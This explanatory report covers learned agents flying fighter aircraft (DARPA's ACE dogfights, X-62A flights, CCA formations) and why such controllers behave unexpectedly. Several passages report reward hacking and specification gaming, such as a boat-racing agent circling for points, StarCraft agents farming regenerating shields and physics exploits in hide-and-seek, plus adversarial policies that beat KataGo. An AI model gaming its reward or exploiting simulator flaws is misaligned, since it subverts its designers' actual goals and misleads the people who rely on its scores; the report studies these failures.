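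The perfect scores against humans also make the agents look more consistent than they were. A win rate against one opponent is a weak basis for predicting what an agent will do against another. The Lockheed team's agent beat an expert pilot every time, but in the team's own tests before submission, it won only 191 of 300 fights against other agents, losing 57 and drawing 52. It fought 100 times against each of three opponents: an early version of itself and two low-level policies of the kind it was built from. The starting positions included bad ones.

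### From the simulator to a real F-16

DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) says the program saved a year or more by skipping the small drones and going straight to a full-size jet. The jet was the X-62A, or VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 operated by the US Air Force Test Pilot School. It can imitate the handling of other aircraft, and an agent could send it commands as if still controlling the simulated model. In December 2022, agents from four developers flew it: EpiSci, PhysicsAI, APL and Shield AI, which had bought Heron Systems the year before. A safety pilot was on board, ready to take over.

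The Aviationist (2026) counts 12 flights between 1 and 16 December, split between two programmes. ACE's agents dogfought computer-generated opponents. Agents from an Air Force Research Laboratory programme fought one-on-one against a simulated enemy beyond visual range, where aircraft normally fight with missiles. In both programmes, the agents flew the aircraft and chose its manoeuvres. The opponents and weapons were simulated, so the flights provided little evidence about whether an agent could recognise a real target and none about how it would handle a live weapon.

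The ACE programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said that the team had no major problems but found "some differences" from the simulation results. DARPA did not specify them in its announcement. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said it was critical to fly agents to check how live flight differs from the simulator.

In Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an engineer who worked on the project writes that simulation and real flight "do not match one-to-one". Shield AI, the developer, trained its agents by reinforcement learning in millions of simulated dogfights a day, against a league of increasingly capable opponents. During early test flights, the pilots found that the agent was too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied its closing speed to its distance from the target, and the engineers built this into the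 training. Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved immediately.

This is the clearest public example of unwanted behaviour by a learned agent in a real fighter, and the behaviour resembles what the simulator rewarded in 2020. It is unclear whether the old scoring caused it, because Shield AI has not said which reward it used to train this agent. The pilots could describe the remedy in a sentence, but the engineers applied it through training, so the agent acquired a learned tendency rather than a written rule.

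Before the agents flew, the developers imposed much stricter limits than those in the competition. Shield AI lists "knock-it-off" criteria, conditions under which a practice fight must stop.

| | AlphaDogfight simulator, 2020 | X-62A flights |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum altitude | 1,000 feet | 10,000 feet |
| Minimum separation | None in the scoring; gun damage greatest at 500 feet | 1,000 feet |
| Structural limits of the aircraft | Not in the agents' training | Added before live flight |
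| Weapons | Simulated | Simulated |

To qualify for flight, an agent had to kill its opponent in more than 90 per cent of the fights it started with an advantage, and die in fewer than 10 per cent of those it started on the defensive. It also had to meet standards for smooth control, acceleration forces and gun accuracy. Most of these criteria concern outcomes, not the moves that lead to them.

ACE studied how pilots responded to the agents. At the University of Iowa, test pilots rode in L-29 jet trainers with sensors that recorded their physiological responses, as an indication of whether they trusted the software to handle a dogfight while they managed a larger battle. But a pilot can be relaxed without being able to predict the aircraft's next move. Shield AI's engineers asked more directly in their debriefings whether pilots could anticipate and understand the agent's decisions, but the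 company has not published the answers.

### The dogfights of September 2023

Over two weeks in September 2023, agents flew the X-62A against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these flights the first such tests in the air. The team began with the agent defending, moved on to attacks, and ended with nose-to-nose passes. Some fights started with the X-62A at a disadvantage.

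*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, which seems likely for a nose-to-nose pass, they would have covered the remaining distance in about 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot surprised by the agent's move at that point would have had almost no time to correct it.

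Two people aboard the X-62A monitored its systems and switched between agents. They could disengage the software at any time, but Kohler reports that they never needed the safety switch during the dogfights. An official in a DARPA video quoted in TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* also reports "no violations of the training rules", which cover safety and ethical norms. The agents had therefore learned, or been forced by something else, to fight within limits that their 2020 predecessors had not learned.

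These statements leave it unclear how much of the good behaviour came from the agents themselves. According to The Air Current, the X-62A has an older, separate system that monitors more than 200 limits and hands the aircraft to the safety pilot when the experimental software approaches one. The officials' assurances cover the pilots' decisions to intervene and the rules of practice combat, but not how often this system intervened over the whole campaign, which would better measure how close the agents came to flying unsafely.

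#### Twenty-one flights

Sources disagree on how many flights there were. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the agents completed 21 missions before the dogfights began. Defense News counts 21 flights in all between December 2022 and September 2023, and DefenseScoop (2024) attributes the same total for that period to the Department of Defense. TWZ divides the 21 flights into three test windows, and Defense News dates the flying to December 2022, April 2023 and September 2023. The third window must therefore be the one with the dogfights, so the 21 flights include them. The number flown against the human pilot is not public.

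During those 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. They reprogrammed the agents almost daily and sometimes loaded new software after take-off. These changes make the record harder to interpret, because the team tested a series of different agents from several developers. An agent that behaved well in September was not the one that had flown in December. Anyone predicting how a particular version would behave could rely on only a few flights, perhaps only one.

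#### Who won?

Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that officials withheld the agents' win-loss record for "national security" reasons. Hefron argued that asking who won "doesn't necessarily capture the nuance" of the testing, because the purpose was to show that the team could test such agents safely. That is a reasonable defence of the flights as safety tests, but without the record the public cannot check claims about how well the agents fight.

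Shield AI's president, Brandon Tseng, told TWZ in April 2024 that the company's fighter agent wins 99.9 per cent of its engagements. The quotation does not specify the opponents, the starting positions or whether the fights took place in simulation. The Lockheed agent's win rate varied with its opponents. It won 100 per cent of its fights against one human and 64 per cent against three other agents.

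### Flights since then

In May 2024, the Secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall, rode in the X-62A for an hour while software flew it against a crewed F-16. Copp (2024), in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard flew against*, reports that the two jets flew within 1,000 feet of each other, at more than 550 miles per hour and in turns that reached five times the force of gravity. If that distance is exact, the jets were at or inside the separation limit that Shield AI lists. Copp also reports that there had been only about two dozen similar flights since the first dogfight in September 2023, and that some versions of the software were already beating human pilots.

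Kendall said afterwards that he had seen enough to trust the software, which was still learning, to decide whether to launch weapons in war, though he added that humans would always oversee their use. The flight provided little support for that trust. It showed the software manoeuvring well against one known aircraft in cleared airspace. Deciding whether to fire also requires identifying the target and judging what else the missile might hit, which the flight did not test.

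DARPA followed ACE with Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), which extends the work from one-on-one dogfights to beyond-visual-range combat involving several aircraft. In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab flew Centaur, an agent developed by the German company Helsing, on a Gripen E with a pilot on board. Centaur manoeuvred the jet in beyond-visual-range engagements and signalled when to fire, but the pilot decided whether to release a weapon.

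Later X-62A tests covered missile evasion. In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced the results of Have Remy, a project in which students at the Test Pilot School helped design, train and fly the company's agents. According to The Aviationist, the students defined a scenario in which the aircraft had to fly near its limits to escape a missile. Lockheed then trained agents in billions of simulated missions and flew them through more than 100 test points. A test point is one planned trial, and a flight usually includes several, so the number of flights may have been quite small.

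In Have Remy, the learned software flew the aircraft and chose how to evade. Pilots evading missiles also release decoys and jam radars, but it is not public whether the agent controlled either. The kind of missile the scenario assumed and how often the agent would have survived are also not public. Lockheed says the flights demonstrated "robust sim-to-real transfer", meaning that behaviour learned in simulation carried over to the real aircraft. This claim is more useful than a win rate for judging predictability, because testers can see in advance what an agent will do if the simulator matches reality. The company also had the students assess algorithms that measure how closely an agent's performance in flight matches its performance in simulation, but it has not published the measurements.

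### Collaborative combat aircraft in formation

All of the flights described so far had a pilot on board who could take over, but CCAs have no cockpit. In February, Singsit (2026) reported in *Shield AI joins USAF CCA programme as mission autonomy provider* that the Air Force had chosen Shield AI as a supplier of mission software for its CCA programme. By September, Anduril's YFQ-44A, a CCA, had flown alongside F-35 fighters, but the company was still working towards a true demonstration of crewed and uncrewed aircraft operating as a team, according to Newdick (2026) in *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*. Trevithick (2026) reported in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* that the Air Force was preparing that month to include CCAs in a large exercise for the first time.

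According to Shield AI, its Hivemind software flew several Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) in formation on 26 October 2026. Comoglio (2026), in *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*, reports the company's account and places the flight a few weeks after an F-22 pilot directed a CCA in flight. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reports that the aircraft also carried out beyond-visual-range tactics for fighting other aircraft, and that both were firsts for CCAs flown by Hivemind.

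Public evidence does not establish that the agents which dogfought over California in 2023 now fly CCAs, although the same company developed software for both. Shield AI describes its approach as a mixture of AI techniques that uses reinforcement learning "where appropriate", so the name Hivemind does not indicate whether a particular behaviour was learned. The task does not indicate this either, because engineers can write rules for keeping formation, and a simulated fighter with four hand-written states can patrol, commit to an attack and break off beyond visual range.

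Much of the early CCAs' behaviour appears to be prescribed. The Aviationist describes them as taxiing, taking off and landing by themselves, and patrolling between preset waypoints until someone gives them a task. It expects harder skills, such as evading missiles, to come with the next generation. It is not public which software on the October flights was learned and which followed written rules, whether the tactics involved real or simulated opponents, what recognised the targets, or who would have authorised a shot. Without these facts, nobody outside the programme can tell whether the flights were evidence about learned behaviour.

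### Unexpected behaviour and good news

In both simulation and flight, learned agents have behaved in ways that experienced pilots found hard to counter or did not want. Banger could not cope with attacks that real pilots rarely practise, and the test pilots of the X-62A had to ask for a less aggressive agent. The training method makes such differences from human habits likely. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, ACE's developers let their agents teach themselves in "billions" of simulations instead of feeding them hundreds of pilots' reports. In both cases the behaviour was a consistent tendency rather than a sudden, inexplicable act, and people recognised it after watching a few fights and could then expect it.

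Rarer surprises may go unreported, because the people who would know about them have reasons not to publish them. Almost all public accounts come from DARPA, the Air Force and the companies, or from journalists they briefed. Shield AI and Lockheed Martin are competing to sell combat software, and DARPA set out to increase trust in it. To its credit, Shield AI reported its over-aggressive agent, but it did so in a case study about a problem it had already solved. A company would have less reason to publish a fault that its engineers could not explain, and the Air Force would have good reason to classify one that revealed a weakness an enemy could exploit.

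The absence of reported accidents is somewhat stronger evidence, since a crash or an injured pilot would be difficult to hide. It shows that these agents, flying with safety pilots and automatic limits, did not cause an obvious disaster in a small number of flights. All the X-62A dogfights took place in controlled airspace, with simulated weapons and an opponent who had agreed to the rules. No publicly reported flight has tested how a learned agent responds when an enemy jams its sensors or an airliner crosses the line of fire.

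## Why do learned controllers act in ways their designers did not expect?

The over-aggressive agent in the X-62A flew as it had been trained to, which was not quite what the pilots wanted. Nothing in Shield AI's account suggests that it was malfunctioning. Researchers have traced such unexpected behaviour to several causes, which often occur together. Most of the careful measurements come from games, small drones and simulated robots, because air forces rarely publish theirs.

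### The reward stands in for the goal

Nobody can write "fight like a good pilot" as a formula, so designers reward something measurable that usually goes with it. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *DRG-MAPPO*, trained software for simulated combat between teams of aircraft. The learned part chooses tactics and decides when to launch missiles, while an autopilot flies the aircraft. One part of the reward at each step is

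(1 − θ/π) · exp(−d/D)

where θ is the angle between the aircraft's direction of flight and the line to the nearest enemy, d is the distance to that enemy and D is the maximum engagement range. The value is highest when the aircraft flies straight at an enemy close by. Other parts of the reward cover kills, losses, incoming missiles and leaving the area, but none covers nearly hitting another aircraft.

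The following example uses this formula with invented numbers. Two jets approach each other head-on, closing at 500 metres per second, and D is 10 kilometres. The controller collects the reward once a second and can either fly straight at the enemy or keep its nose 45° to one side, which avoids any risk of collision. (For simplicity, the distances are the same in both cases.)

| Distance | Flying straight at the enemy | 45° to one side |
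|---|---|---|
| 1,500 m | 0.861 | 0.646 |
| 1,000 m | 0.905 | 0.679 |
| 500 m | 0.951 | 0.713 |
| Total | 2.717 | 2.038 |

The safer course earns 0.679 fewer points. Suppose the designers notice this and add a collision penalty of 5 points, including the rewards a destroyed jet can no longer earn. If flying straight carries a 10 per cent chance of collision, the expected penalty is 0.5 points, so training will still favour flying straight. The safer course scores higher only if the chance of collision exceeds 0.679/5, or 13.6 per cent. The designers have therefore accepted a risk of up to about one mid-air collision in every seven head-on passes, probably without realising it. The damage formula in the AlphaDogfight Trials created a similar incentive because it awarded more damage at shorter distances.

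Designers can do this calculation before they train anything. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) proposes a version for self-driving cars that works out the kilometres per crash that a reward function implicitly sets as acceptable. Some air-combat researchers now weigh similar trade-offs when they choose penalties. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the penalties are meant to give an aircraft a negative total reward if it destroys two opponents and then hits the boundary of the area. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave neither side a reward when its opponent failed, because the drones might otherwise have learned to make each other crash.

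Such fixes only close the loopholes that designers think of. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour, most of them directly from the researchers involved. In one, a team rewarded software for damaging enemy units in the strategy game StarCraft II. Some of these units had shields that regenerate, so the software learned to leave them alive, let the shields recover and damage them again. In a boat-racing game, an agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets whenever they reappeared. It scored on average 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the race. Anyone who looked only at the score would have thought training was going very well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such loopholes a practical daily issue and advises developers to log measures of the real task separately from the reward.

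A reward usually matches the real goal in ordinary situations and diverges from it in strange ones. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives the example of a traffic controller that scored well by making cars wait indefinitely on motorway on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do. The paper proposes a more general remedy, which is to penalise a policy for straying into situations that a trusted policy would rarely reach. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, trained policies to do as well as possible under the worst reward function that still agreed, to a chosen degree, with the designers' own. In tests that included traffic control and blood-glucose management, these policies had better worst-case results than those trained with the earlier method. Handling situations that the trusted policy rarely or never meets remains an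 open problem. An air force might also dislike this remedy, because a controller that stays close to what trusted pilots do is less likely to find a winning manoeuvre that they have never tried.

### Mistakes in the simulator

A second problem, which even a perfect reward would not fix, is that every simulator gets some things wrong. Training searches millions of simulated fights for whatever scores well. If exploiting an error in the simulated physics raises the score, training reinforces that behaviour just as it would a real tactic.

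Dharna and colleagues describe how teams playing hide-and-seek in a simulated room learned to slide across the floor on top of boxes, because the physics software let them push themselves along without touching the ground. Other players forced ramps out through the walls. In another StarCraft experiment, the software learned to move its units out of the area where it controlled them, and the game's built-in program then took over the fighting. The rewards rose steadily during training, and the researchers thought the software was learning to fight.

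The risk may be greater when the simulator is a neural network, which developers use because it can be faster than calculating the physics. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained walking policies for a four-legged robot inside such simulators and then tested them in a conventional physics model. Every simulator that Singh trained from scratch produced policies that fell over or stood still. One of them predicted the next instant of the test physics more accurately than a published simulator that did produce walking policies. The study covers only one simulated robot on flat ground, and some of the failures may have come from simulator inaccuracy that the policies did not exploit. Even so, the results suggest that a simulator's short-term accuracy is not a reliable guide to whether policies trained in it will work.

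Often the mismatch between simulation and reality only makes a controller somewhat worse. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025), learned drone controllers had 35 to 60 per cent more time-weighted tracking error in real experiments than in simulation, but all of them completed the planned sequence and settled at the right values. A commander can allow for that kind of reduced accuracy. A tactic that depends on a simulator error is more dangerous because it may fail completely in the real aircraft.

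The usual remedy is to try the controller in a second simulator. *E2E-Fly* (2026) tests unmodified policies for small drones in a simulator other than the one used in training before flying them. *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (2023) describes a Norwegian Defence Research Establishment system that can expose air-combat agents to several simulations with different characteristics. A second simulator reveals an error in the first only if it doesn't have the same error. If both supply the enemy's exact position, a tactic that depends on it will pass in both but may fail with a real radar.

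### Rare situations and growing errors

Training improves a controller's average performance over the situations in the simulator, but a controller with a high average can still fail completely in a rare situation. Suppose it wins 95 per cent of its simulated fights but always loses in one situation that comes up once in 100,000 fights. Fixing that weakness would raise the average by only about 0.001 percentage points, so training will hardly ever fix it. If the same situation came up in one real fight in ten, the win rate would drop to about 85 per cent, even though the controller had not changed. Such a change in how often situations occur is called distribution shift, and even very long training in the same simulator does little to prevent the losses it causes.

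The agents in the X-62A had narrow training by this standard. They flew without real sensors or hostile opponents. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a test pilot's paper, reports that the teams also received a fixed task and training method.

Distribution shift can also build up during a single flight, because each action affects the next situation. Suppose the real air differs slightly from the simulated air and pushes an aircraft e = 1 millimetre further off its expected path at every step, with 50 steps per second. If the existing error also grows or shrinks by a factor g at each step, the error after n steps is

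e · (gⁿ − 1) / (g − 1)

With g = 0.98, the controller keeps correcting and the error levels off at 5 centimetres. With g = 1.02, the error reaches 8.5 centimetres after one second and 7 metres after five. A one-second test would hardly distinguish the two controllers. In practice, g may rise during the flight because the aircraft moves into situations that the controller's training covered less and less well.

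*Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) reports something similar in small quadrotors that fly through a series of narrow gaps. Some learned controllers completed the course in simulation but failed on real drones. The simulated and real drones did not differ significantly after the first gap, yet the real ones failed at the second or third. The paper suggests that small shifts accumulated and that each gap left less room to recover before the next.

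Singh found that a short test can hide a simulator's later errors. Simulators that had learned to predict only one step ahead did better at one step than simulators trained on their own longer predictions, but their error after two seconds was 2.6 times as large. When Singh deleted 30 per cent of a simulator's weights, it kept 90 per cent of its skill at one step but only 39 per cent at two seconds. A short round of further training restored the shrunken simulators, but engineers who shrink a network to fit an onboard computer could easily miss the loss if they tested only one step ahead. The remedy is to train and test software over the full period for which it will run.

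It would also help if the software could detect when its predictions were unreliable. A common method is to run several networks side by side and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. In Singh's tests, more disagreement usually meant a larger error. But the predicted margin of error, which should have contained the true outcome 68 per cent of the time, contained it only 4.6 per cent of the time. Such an estimate can rank situations by uncertainty, but it badly understates how wrong the software might be.

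### An opponent who searches for the rare situation

Situations that are rare in training may be more common in war, because an enemy has good reason to find them and cause them. The best evidence comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human. The attacking program did not play Go well, but it won more than 97 per cent of its games by steering KataGo into positions where KataGo made serious blunders. Human experts learned to use the same method without a computer's help, and it also worked against other superhuman Go programs that the attacking program had never trained against.

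*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to train the program on examples of the losing positions. The second was to have the attacker and the defender take turns training against each other for nine rounds. The third was to use a different type of neural network from KataGo's. None of the defended programs withstood a newly trained attacker.

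| KataGo version | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No special defence (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Trained on example positions (December 2023) | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on example positions (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |

The defences did work against attacks they had already faced, and one defended version never lost to the original attacker. But when the researchers trained that attacker further, using 8 per cent as much computation as the defence had taken, its win rate rose from 0 to 92 per cent. Most of the successful attacks were variations on a single pattern that amateur players can easily learn to handle. The type of network was not the cause, so Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program trains against itself and rarely faces a very different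 opponent. Many air-combat controllers also learn partly through self-play.

Some differences between air combat and Go make a learned controller harder to exploit, and others make it easier to exploit. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position and train against a frozen copy of it, whereas an enemy air force would normally see a controller only in action, and only a few times. Speed, fuel and turning radius also limit the situations an opponent can create. But Go should be unusually easy to defend in, because both players see the whole board and have a limited set of legal moves. KataGo also became harder to beat when it searched more before each move, and a controller that acts fifty times a second has little time to search. An air force can gain some protection by keeping its networks secret and having a separate team keep attacking them. Given the Go results, it would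 be unwise to treat a long winning record as proof that no such weakness exists.

### Several autonomous systems at once

Two controllers can each behave well in tests and still behave badly when they meet. Suppose two hostile states each patrol a border with an uncrewed jet that responds to an approaching aircraft by flying towards it 20 per cent faster than it is approaching. Against a test aircraft that approaches at a steady 10 metres per second, each jet flies at 12. Against each other, starting from the same speed, they reach about 60 metres per second after ten responses and more than 380 after twenty, which takes ten seconds at two responses per second. Neither state could have found this by testing its own jet against a steady opponent, and neither will share its software with the other for a joint test.

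The two jets in this example could be following written rules, but learning makes the problem harder. Over several rounds, the hide-and-seek teams each developed new tactics in response to the other's, and their designers did not foresee the outcome. Two air forces that train their controllers separately will find out how the controllers interact only when the aircraft meet.

CNAS connects such risks to the theory of "normal accidents", which Charles Perrow developed after studying disasters like the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways that nobody has foreseen. If the system is also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure quickly causes the next, people have no time to work out what is happening. At Three Mile Island, pumps failed, several automatic safety systems started and the operators reacted, all within 13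 seconds. They took eight minutes to discover that one crucial valve was closed, and more than two hours to discover that another was stuck open.

The main military case in the CNAS report is the Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Neither shootdown is known to have involved a learned controller. In the first, the software misclassified a British Tornado as a missile, the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft failed, and the operator trusted the software and approved the shot. The army then kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing, but this created a new way for an operator to fire by mistake. Nine days later, a Patriot reported an incoming missile that did not exist, and the operator brought the system to "ready". Because it was in automatic mode, it fired at once, and its missile hit an American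 F/A-18.

The Patriots fired in 11 engagements and hit friendly aircraft in two of them, or 18 per cent. But allied aircraft made 41,000 flights, so there was only about one shootdown per 20,000 flights. A test programme of a few dozen flights would be unlikely to reveal a fault that rare.

Critics can fairly object that the theory is hard to disprove, because it predicts that accidents will happen eventually, which is also true of crewed aircraft, but gives no rate. CNAS itself acknowledges that nuclear power and space travel have become safer since the 1970s. The theory is more useful as design advice, because it identifies the need to preserve slack. Designers can keep aircraft further apart, limit how quickly they respond to one another, or require a pause before any weapon release. These measures slow operations, and no state can impose them on enemy aircraft, which are also part of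 the system.

### Changes after retraining

Engineers usually correct these faults with more training, which also adjusts weights that produce behaviour nobody wanted to change. Suppose a controller wins 9,500 of 10,000 test fights. After retraining, it wins 50 that it used to lose and loses 30 that it used to win. Its score rises to 9,520, but it now fails in 30 situations that its pilots believed were safe.

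Singh gave 18 copies of the published simulator brief extra training on new data. All 18 became more accurate at predicting one and eight steps ahead, yet policies trained in 13 of them failed. Twenty steps of extra training at the original learning rate were enough to ruin a simulator that had previously produced walking robots. This evidence about controllers is indirect, because Singh retrained the simulator, not the controller. But it does show that a little retraining can make a working network fail, and that the usual accuracy figures may improve when this happens.

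The best available precaution is to repeat every earlier test after each change and list the individual results that differ, rather than compare averages. This is easy in simulation, but the X-62A's developers changed their agents almost daily and could not have repeated every test flight each time.

If aircraft go on learning after delivery, nobody can do this for the whole fleet. A soldier who can operate one howitzer can operate any other of the same model. But Matt Scherer, writing for the Future of Life Institute, argues that with weapons that learn in use, an officer would also need "unit familiarity" with each machine.

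### Human pilots also surprise their commanders

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that commanders have never been able to predict exactly how their pilots will act. Pilots panic, disobey, misread instruments and shoot at their own side. CNAS describes how the crew of Air France Flight 447 lost their airspeed readings in 2009, a rare but minor fault, then made a series of inexplicable errors and crashed a flyable aircraft into the Atlantic. If learned controllers make fewer mistakes than people, a few strange ones might seem acceptable.

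Two groups can make the same number of mistakes on average but differ in how likely all their members are to fail at once. Suppose each of 100 pilots in the same situation has a 1 per cent chance of firing at the wrong aircraft, independently of the others. On average, one will, and the chance that all of them will is practically zero. Now replace them with 100 copies of one policy that has a 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw that produces the same error. The expected number of mistakes is still one, but there is a 99 per cent chance that no aircraft makes the mistake and a 1 per cent chance that they all do. CNAS makes the same point without the numbers, arguing that human variety protects an army against mass failure.

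The contrast is less sharp in practice. People with the same training make some of the same mistakes, and an army investigation criticised the whole Patriot community for "trusting the system without question". Crewed aircraft also share software, and the computers on the eight F-22s failed together at the date line. Identical controllers also have an advantage, because test results for one apply to all and engineers can correct every aircraft at once.

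A commander's other advantage with human pilots is being human too. The commander knows that pilots want to survive, understand what the mission is for, and would find certain orders absurd, and so can guess what a pilot will do in a situation they have never discussed. In 1983, a Soviet computer system reported that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles and reported a malfunction. A learned controller has this kind of common sense only to the extent that its training happened to produce it. It can also make mistakes that no person would. CNAS cites an image-recognition network that identified patterns resembling television static as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence.

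An air force could try to restore some of the variety found among human pilots by training several different policies and spreading them across its fleet, but it would have to test each one separately. The Go results suggest that the benefit might also be smaller than it looks. The attack on KataGo worked against programs that other people had built, and changing the type of network did not remove the weakness. Policies that learn by similar methods can end up with the same weakness even if they share no code.

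## Can an aircraft be unpredictable to its enemy and predictable to its commander?

Designers try to remove surprises caused by badly chosen rewards and simulator errors, but they may want a fighter to remain unpredictable to its enemy. An enemy who can foresee which way the fighter will turn can aim at where it will be. Its commander also wants to foresee what it will do, so the two aims seem to conflict. The campaign page *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons* calls these weapons "unpredictable by design", on the grounds that their makers program them to behave unpredictably to stay ahead of enemy systems.

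### A game of left and right

Suppose a pursuer is about to fire, and the evader has to break left or right. The pursuer must aim before seeing the turn. The evader survives with probability 0.2 if the pursuer guesses the direction correctly, and 0.8 if not.

| Evader's plan | Survival if the pursuer guesses left | Survival if the pursuer guesses right |
|---|---|---|
| Always break left | 0.2 | 0.8 |
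| Always break right | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An evader that always breaks to the same side, left or right, does well until the pursuer learns the habit, and then survives only one time in five. If the evader chooses its side by flipping a fair coin, the pursuer is wrong half the time, whichever side it picks. The evader survives 80% of the time when the pursuer is wrong, so its overall probability of survival is (0.5 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.5.

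Game theorists call the coin toss a mixed strategy, in which the player sets the probability of each move in advance and leaves the choice to chance. If the evader picks its favoured side with probability p, a pursuer who knows this will aim there, and the evader survives with probability 0.8 − 0.6p. A 60/40 split gives 0.44, compared with 0.5 for a fair coin. The pursuer can also toss a fair coin, which holds the evader's chance of survival to 0.5 whatever the evader does, so neither side can guarantee itself a better result.

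The pursuer gains nothing from knowing that the evader uses a fair coin to choose its moves. Only the result of each toss has to stay secret, so the evader's air force could give every commander a manual that states the odds.

The calculation gets harder when the weapon takes longer to arrive. Isaacs's *The Problem of Aiming and Evasion* considers a battleship that moves one step left or right at a time while a bomber waits to drop its only bomb. If the bomb takes one move to fall, the ship should toss a fair coin. If it takes two, a fair coin is a poor choice, because left-then-right and right-then-left both return the ship to its starting point, and a bomber who aims there hits half the time. According to Ferguson's *On Discrete Evasion Games with a Two-Move Information Lag*, the ship should keep its last direction with probability 0.618 and reverse with probability 0.382. The bomber's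 chance of a hit is then at most 0.382.

The ship has three possible positions after two moves, but making them equally likely does not keep the bomber's chance of a hit down to a third. Isaacs shows that a ship that does this will sometimes leave itself with only one possible next move, and a bomber who waits for that moment can hit at least half the time. The ship has to give up some safety now to remain unpredictable later. For a bomb that takes three moves to fall, Ferguson could only establish that the bomber's best achievable chance is between 0.284 and 0.294.

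### When good timing beats chance

Engineers have applied the same idea, without machine learning, to missiles. *Stochastic Analysis of the Interception of Maneuvering Antisurface Missiles* (Lipman, Shinar and Oshman, 1997) models an attacking missile that cannot detect the approaching interceptor and follows a random sequence of manoeuvres.

But randomness is not always the best defence. In *Bang-Bang Evasion*, Mudrik and Oshman (2025) simulated the last three seconds before a missile reaches an aircraft. The missile followed proportional navigation, a standard guidance rule that turns it as the direction to its target changes. It could turn three times as hard as the aircraft, and the table below assumes that it destroys the aircraft if it passes within one metre.

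| Aircraft's manoeuvre | Chance that the missile destroys it |
|---|---|
| Hard turns, timed from estimates of the missile's motion | 0.2 |
| Hard turns, reversed at random moments | 0.4 |
| Smooth random motion | about 0.9 |
| Regular weaving | about 0.9 |

Random reversals doubled the aircraft's risk compared with well-timed ones. Smooth random motion helped no more than regular weaving, partly because the aircraft seldom turned as hard as it could. The missile in this simulation reacts to the aircraft but does not predict its next turn, so being unpredictable gives the aircraft little advantage. If the missile's designers learned the timing rule, they could write guidance software that accounts for it, and some randomness would probably become useful again.

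### Randomness in trained policies

Some reinforcement-learning methods train a policy to stay partly random by adding a bonus to the reward. Leaving out the discount factor, the policy maximises the expected sum, over all time steps, of

r_t + α·H_t

where r_t is the ordinary reward, H_t is the entropy of the policy's choice at step t, and α sets how much entropy counts. Entropy measures how hard a choice is to predict. It is zero when one action is certain and highest when all actions are equally likely.

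For a single decision, the best policy under this objective gives each action a probability proportional to e^(value/α). If breaking left is worth 1.0, breaking right is worth 0.9 and α is 0.1, the policy breaks left 73 per cent of the time. If α is 0.01, it almost always breaks left.

Pope and colleagues trained their AlphaDogfight agent this way to encourage exploration. *Active Perception in Adversarial Scenarios using Maximum Entropy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a reason that fits the evasion game better, calling highly uncertain behaviour "a desired property against an adversary". Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, agree that random policies are harder to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent can learn to beat a player who always picks rock by picking paper. They add that when an agent can observe everything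 relevant and faces no adapting opponent, there is always a policy without randomness that does at least as well as any random one.

A policy trained with randomness does not have to act randomly in flight. Eysenbach and Levine point out that many researchers train a random policy and then evaluate a version that always takes the same action in the same situation. In Pope and colleagues' agent, the high-level network always activated the low-level policy it ranked highest. It is not public whether the agents on the X-62A, or any learned software on CCAs, choose manoeuvres at random in flight. The campaigners' claim is therefore plausible for some weapons, but the public record does not establish it for these aircraft.

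The bonus also does not produce the right odds for the evasion game. Suppose the practice opponent always guesses left. Breaking right then gives the aircraft a 0.8 chance of survival and breaking left gives it 0.2, so with α at 0.1 the policy learns to break right 99.8 per cent of the time. The first enemy to notice this would cut the aircraft's chance of survival to about 0.2. To learn to break each way about half the time, the policy has to train against opponents who adapt to it.

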